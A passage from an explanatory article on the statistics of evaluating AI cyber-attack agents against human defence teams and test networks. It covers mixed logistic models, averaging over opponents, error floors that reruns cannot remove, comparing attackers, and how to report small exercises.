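"New" teams means teams from the same population as those in the exercise. If the four teams were students, the 75% applies to other students, and no formula can extend it to professionals. AISI similarly concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but did not extend the claim to well-defended networks because AISI's test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling.

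### From average opposition to all opposition

Suppose an attacker is one logit above average opposition (m + a = 1), which gives it a 73% chance of success against an average team on an average network. If team strengths have a standard deviation of 1 logit and network difficulties a standard deviation of 1.5, its average success rate across new teams and networks is about 67%.

The average is lower because strong opposition reduces the attacker's chance of success more than weak opposition increases it. Opposition two logits weaker than average raises that chance from 73% to 95%, but opposition two logits stronger lowers it to 27%.

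Duan, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Group Means in Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, needed averages of this kind for diabetes trials, because doctors want to know how often patients will have a problem as well as which treatment is better. They used a standard approximation, which divides the logit by √(1 + 0.346σ²). Here σ² is the summed variance of the random effects, 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. The approximation has four steps:

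1. Think of a match with logit x as one that the attacker wins if x plus luck is above zero. Luck then follows a logistic distribution.
2. A new team and a new network shift the logit by a further random amount, which has a normal distribution with variance 3.25.
3. The logistic distribution is close to a normal distribution with variance 1/0.346 = 2.89. The two curves never differ by more than 0.0095, according to *Detecting differentially methylated regions in bisulfite sequencing data using quasi-binomial mixed models* (2021). Luck and opposition together are therefore roughly normal with variance 2.89 + 3.25 = 6.14.
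4. This is √(6.14/2.89) = 1.46 times the standard deviation of luck alone. Making the noise 1.46 times larger has the same effect on the probability of winning as dividing the logit by 1.46. The logit of 1 becomes 0.69, which is a probability of about 67%.

Exact numerical integration gives 66%. Simulation gives the same answer and also shows how much the chance varies between opponents:

```
d <- rnorm(100000, 0, 1)
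s <- rnorm(100000, 0, 1.5)
p <- plogis(1 - d - s)
mean(p)
quantile(p, c(0.05, 0.95))
```

*Robust Covariate Adjustment in Multi-Center Randomized Trials* (2025) describes the same procedure for hospitals and advises against averaging over the estimated effects of the actual hospitals when some have few patients. A similar problem arises with only four matches per team. Pooled estimates of team strength vary less than the true strengths, so averaging over them would give a result too close to 73%.

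The last line of the code shows that for 90% of new combinations of team and network, the attacker's chance of success is between 12% and 98%. An organisation that reads only the 67% average might expect to stop one attack in three, when its own team and network could stop 88% of attacks or only 2%. A report should therefore give the range along with the average.

Averaging over teams and networks moves an attacker's success rate towards 50%. An attacker with a logit of −2 has a 12% chance of success against an average team on an average network, but succeeds in 21% of matches across new teams and networks. Reporting only the 12% would make the attacker look less dangerous than it is. This is an easy mistake to make, since researchers mostly report the conditional result (here, the 12%), according to *Marginalization in nonlinear mixed-effects models with an application to dose-response analysis*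 (2017).

All these figures treat the attacker's logit as known. If its standard error is 1, the 95% interval for the average success rate runs from about 34% to 88%, and the range for new combinations widens from 12–98% to about 8–99%. Uncertainty about the spreads would widen both further.

For a team that has already played, the analyst can use that team's estimate instead of averaging over the whole population. *A general class of shared gamma frailty models for risk prediction* (2026) distinguishes predictions for a particular group, for a group with the mean effect and for the population as a whole. For example, the company that fielded D4 might want to know how A1 would do against D4 on a new network. The logit is 0.59 + 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.64, and averaging over only the networks' variance of 1 gives a probability of about 63%.

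### A limit that reruns cannot remove

An AI attacker is cheap to rerun, so an organiser might hope to measure its success against average opposition as precisely as they like. With four teams and four networks, this is impossible. The average strength of four teams differs from the population average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5 logits. For four networks with a spread of 1.5, the figure is 0.75. Together they give a standard error of

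√(1/4 + 2.25/4) = 0.90 logits,

even if every match ran a million times and no team learned anything. For an attacker with an estimated logit of 1, the 95% interval for its chance against average opposition can't be narrower than about 32% to 94%, unless the analyst already knows something about the baseline.

Only more teams and networks lower this limit:

| Teams | Networks | Smallest possible standard error (logits) |
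|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.45 |

Extra networks help more than extra teams here because networks vary more. Reaching 0.3 logits would take about 36 of each.

Ordinary intervals do not reflect this limit, because they shrink with every rerun. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend a simple Bayesian interval for small AI evaluations, which treats every success rate as equally plausible beforehand. A1's four wins in four matches then give a 95% interval of 48% to 99%. Each match had a different team and a different network, so if both were drawn at random, the four results are independent and the interval is reasonable for A1's success against new teams on new networks. But if the organisers reran each match ten times and A1 won all 40, the same calculation would give 91% to 100%. That would be reasonable if the 40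 matches had used 40 different teams and 40 different networks, but it is much too narrow when there were only four of each.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reports that brain-imaging researchers have made this mistake for years. They typically show many people the same few pictures or words, then draw conclusions about, say, nouns in general. In a sample of 100 experiments, 63 should have allowed for differences between the stimuli. In most of the real data sets that Westfall and colleagues reanalysed, the usual method inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%. In their simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, the correct model reduced the apparent effect by 17% with 16 people and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 people and 16 stimuli. Adding people made the error worse, just as rerunning an attacker against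 the same four teams would.

### Why comparisons are firmer

If A1 and A2 face the same four teams on the same four networks, the team and network effects cancel when we subtract one attacker's average logit from the other's, as in any Rasch comparison. After many reruns, only a_1 − a_2 remains, so the 0.90 logits of error disappear.

Errors from the particular teams and networks used don't disappear from a comparison if the attackers faced different opposition. If A1 and A2 played in separate exercises, each with its own four teams and four networks, these errors would combine, and the standard error of the comparison would be at least 1.27 logits. Comparing two published success rates from different exercises is therefore harder than interpreting either one alone.

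Interactions limit the precision of a comparison between two attackers even when both face the same teams and networks. If attacker-by-team and attacker-by-network effects each have a spread of 0.5 logits, the standard error of the comparison can't fall below 0.5 logits with four teams and four networks. The spreads measured on AI leaderboards suggest that such effects are common.

Hardy and colleagues express the difference through two reliability coefficients, one for rankings and one for absolute scores. The second counts differences in the general difficulty of the test conditions as error. Suppose attackers have a spread of 1 logit and each plays four matches, against the same four teams and networks. With the spreads used above, ranking reliability is 0.55 and absolute reliability is 0.38. With unlimited reruns and no interactions, ranking reliability rises to 1, but absolute reliability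 rises only to 0.55. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability for all nine benchmarks and close to zero for several.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found a similar gap when predicting results on eight full benchmarks from a subset of their tasks. For the best selection methods, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every kind of test. But the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 90% to as little as 54%.

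Two agents next to each other in a ranking can be in the wrong order even when the rank correlation over dozens of agents is high. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) simulated language models as biased coins, and 80 trials were too few to separate two models with success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. Reports should therefore give the probability of each ordering that matters. In a Bayesian fit, this is the share of posterior samples in which one attacker's ability exceeds the other's.

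The probability that A1 is stronger than A2 is about 70%, where 50% would mean no evidence either way. Bowyer and colleagues' method for two independent records gives 78%, because it does not pull the attackers' estimates towards a common average. The probability that A1 is the strongest of all four can't be higher than 70%, since A1 would also have to be stronger than A3 and A4.

### Reporting the sixteen matches

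A results paragraph for the invented exercise could read:

Each of four AI attackers played each of four teams once and each of four networks once, covering 16 of the 64 possible combinations. A1 reached its goal in 4 of 4 matches and A2 in 3 of 4. We used an additive logistic model with a flat prior on the baseline and normal random effects, whose spreads we set to 1 logit instead of estimating them. We estimate that A1 has an 81% chance of success against an average team on an average network (95% interval roughly 35% to 98%), and we expect it to succeed about 75% of the time across new teams and networks from the same populations. The probability that A1 is stronger than A2 is about 70%, and the probability that it is stronger than A4 is 94%. Changing the attackers' spread to 0.5 or 2 logits moves the A4 figure to 83% or 97%. We did not estimate learning by the teams or advantages of particular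 attackers against particular teams, and the results do not cover other kinds of defenders.

The statement "A1 won 100% of its matches" is true whatever model is used, but it omits that A1 played only four. The usual standard error of a success rate p after n matches, √(p(1−p)/n), is zero when p is 1, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals are often too narrow even with less extreme results. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

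The difference matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a safety rule that applies above 25% correct answers, and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. Suppose an organisation will add safeguards if an attacker is likely to succeed in more than half of its matches across new teams and networks. Under the model, the probability that A1 would exceed that threshold is roughly 90%, which can't be determined from its raw score of 100%.
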